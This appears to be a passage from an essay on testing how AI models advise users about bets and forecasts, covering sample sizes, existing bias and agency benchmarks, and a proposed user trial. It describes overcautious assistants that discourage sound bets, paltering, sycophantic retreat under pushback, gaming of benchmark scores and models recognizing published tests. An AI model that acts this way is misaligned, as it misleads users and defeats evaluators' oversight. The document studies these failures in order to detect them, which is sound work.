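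The developer first measures how often the assistant says that forecasts are unreliable. Chance alone will produce some difference between two sets of replies, so the number of conversations matters. If the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, with an average of *m*, the number needed in each set is

*n* = [1.96√(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the rates are equal, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. If the assistant makes the remark to 60% of users who disagree with the consensus and 45% of those who agree with it, detecting that gap takes about 173 conversations in each set. Detecting a gap between 60% and 55% would take about 1,530 in each set.

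One test can cover all four features. With two versions of each feature there are 16 combinations, and 22 conversations per combination make 352 in total, with 176 for each version of a feature. It takes about four times as many conversations to find out whether one feature changes the effect of another by 15 points, for example whether disagreeing with the consensus matters more when the stake is large. The conversations should cover many different bets, since 173 replies about one bill mainly show how the assistant treats that bill.

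The developer also has to check the facts in each remark. "97% of day traders lose money" should count as an error because it misstates who was studied. "Experts barely beat chance" should lose points if the assistant applies it to a forecast about a bill due in three months.

Finally, the developer asks the same model in a fresh conversation for the probability that the bill will pass, without mentioning the user, her stake or her 80%. If the model answers 55%, telling the user that she will probably lose contradicts its own forecast, and telling her that nobody can estimate the probability of a political event withholds an estimate it can produce.

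Liang and colleagues' "Bullshit Index" measures such mismatches over many cases. It is 1 minus the absolute correlation between the probability a model assigns to a statement and whether the model asserts it. A value near 1 means that the model's assertions have little relation to the probabilities it assigns. For bets of equal size, a developer could correlate the model's own estimate of the user's advantage (its probability minus the price) with whether it discouraged the user. If it discouraged 60% of the bets that its forecast favoured and 60% of those that its forecast opposed, the correlation would be zero and the index would be 1. The developer would also need to check the sign of the correlation, which the index ignores, because an assistant that discouraged only the bets its forecast favoured would score 0.

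### Existing tests and their gaps

Anthropic's test of political even-handedness is the closest existing template for such a test. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair request the same kind of help but are written from opposing political positions. A grader, usually Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges whether the two replies are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge the other side, and whether the model refuses. Two other models agreed with Sonnet 4.5's judgements of even-handedness 92% and 94% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time.

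Graders can agree with each other and still judge the wrong thing. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed although one of them only looked helpful and neutral and didn't do what the user had asked. An assistant that gave both users in every pair a reply of this kind, such as "Nobody can predict politics", could score high for even-handedness without helping anyone. The test also covers only single replies to short prompts, mostly about American politics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* similarly argues that narrow tests overlook bias that emerges in realistic conversations.

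Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, test whether a model's probabilities fit together logically, which a developer can do without waiting for any outcome. One of their ten checks compares the probability *a* that an event will happen with the probability *b* that it won't. They measure the inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model:

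*V* = −2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

The inconsistency score is zero when the two probabilities add up to 100%, and a model fails the check at 0.01, which corresponds to answers of 50% and 60%. If an assistant told one user that the bill has a 25% chance of passing and another that it has a 35% chance of failing, to discourage both, it would score about 0.18, far above the limit.

On some of the checks, the correlation between consistency and forecasting accuracy was above 0.9. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster to do better on certain checks, it did no better on the others and its forecasts became no more accurate. A model can also pass seven of the ten checks, as they are defined, by answering 50% to every question. An assistant that never gives a probability can't be checked this way.

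*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether assistants leave users in control of their own lives, using 3,000 messages from simulated users across six behaviours. Each reply starts with 10 points, and an AI grader deducts points for specified faults. For example, a reply loses 4 points if its questions don't ask for the most important missing information. That rule would be useful for penalising an assistant that asks the contract buyer questions but not about her savings.

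Two of the six behaviours are particularly relevant. In the first, users ask the model to make an important life decision and say they will act on its answer, and the model scores well by leaving the decision to them. A reply to the day trader such as "Markets are unpredictable, so only you can decide" could score well on this and still be useless. In the second, users have an unusual preference, such as a love of palindromes, that would cost them money, and the model loses points for steering them towards the money. The equivalent here is a user who knows a bet is overpriced but enjoys having money on the result. Anthropic's models gave users the most control overall but did worst on this second behaviour. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the results as a score to maximize.

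Tests of sycophancy mostly measure excessive agreement, so an assistant that discourages every bet could do very well on them. Paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, is harder to grade. Liang and colleagues asked people and an AI judge to identify paltering and other kinds of misleading talk. The human raters barely agreed with one another (0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), although the AI judge matched the majority's view 70% to 90% of the time. Raters would probably agree more on specific questions with fairly clear answers, such as whether the reply mentioned that some forecasters do much better than chance.

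Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working autonomously, trained models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure without making them less capable. A developer could probably raise a poor score on the paired prompts the same way. But Kutasov and colleagues' experience with training on test cases suggests that the score might improve much more than the advice does.

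### A trial with real bets

Only a trial with users can show whether the advice leaves people better off. Sturgeon and colleagues recommend randomized trials of how assistants affect people's control over their lives. Earlier experiments on advice mostly used questions chosen by the researchers. A better trial would recruit people already planning to buy event contracts with their own money, exclude anyone with signs of a gambling problem, and cap the stakes.

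The researchers could randomly give each person one of three assistants. The first would only explain how to place the order. The second would add that even experts forecast badly. The third would ask what the person's confidence was based on, give the most relevant record and state its own estimate. Each person would report a probability and an intended stake before and after the conversation. After the events, the researchers would compare the three groups' Brier scores, based on their final probabilities, and the money they made or lost.

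Event contracts suit such a trial because anyone can look up what a declined bet would have paid, so the researchers can count missed gains as well as avoided losses. If the bets that people dropped after hearing about the experts would have earned 10 cents per dollar on average, the remark was discouraging good bets. When someone decides not to leave a job, nobody can look up how leaving would have turned out.

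The trial would need many people. Suppose a remark lowers users' confidence from 80% to 73%, about as far as a short political message might, and every event has a true chance of 55%. The expected Brier score falls from 0.310 to 0.280, but individual scores vary so much that detecting this would take about 1,200 people per group, each betting on a separate event. If hundreds of them bet on the same bill, a single vote would decide all their scores. Profits vary even more than Brier scores, so the trial could easily fail to detect a small financial benefit.

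Developers might have replaced all three assistants by the time the events were over. The result would still apply to the three kinds of reply, which a developer could reproduce in a newer model. For decisions like the day trader's, the researchers would have to rely on earlier signs, such as whether he then calculated his total result after costs, and ask him a year later how things had turned out.

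### Passing and still giving bad advice

An assistant could treat both users in every pair alike by lecturing both. Because the training penalized mentioning experts, it could also stop doing that and discourage people in other ways, such as leaving out how to place the order or telling everyone to consult a professional. The test should therefore also record whether users got the help they asked for.

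The assistant's advice can also match its separate forecast when both are wrong. A model that had learned excessive caution might give the bill a 40% chance in both conversations when the evidence supported 55%, and only comparing its forecasts with many outcomes would reveal the error. Similarly, the user trial could show good average results even if the advice harmed the minority whose bets were sound.

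A short test can also miss failures that appear later in a conversation. Assistants become more agreeable when users push back, so a model might give the contract buyer a careful first reply and then abandon its estimate as soon as she objects. The developer should continue some of the conversations for several turns, with one simulated user who offers new evidence and another who only repeats that she is sure. The assistant should revise its estimate only in response to the new evidence.

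Models may also recognize a published test. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training predated the blackmail scenario's publication, so that the models couldn't have learned about it beforehand. Lindsey reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading a model's written reasoning may not reveal whether it has recognized a test. But new markets open every day, so a developer can keep writing pairs about bets that weren't in any model's training data, and can check whether the assistant treats them as it treats similar bets in real conversations.
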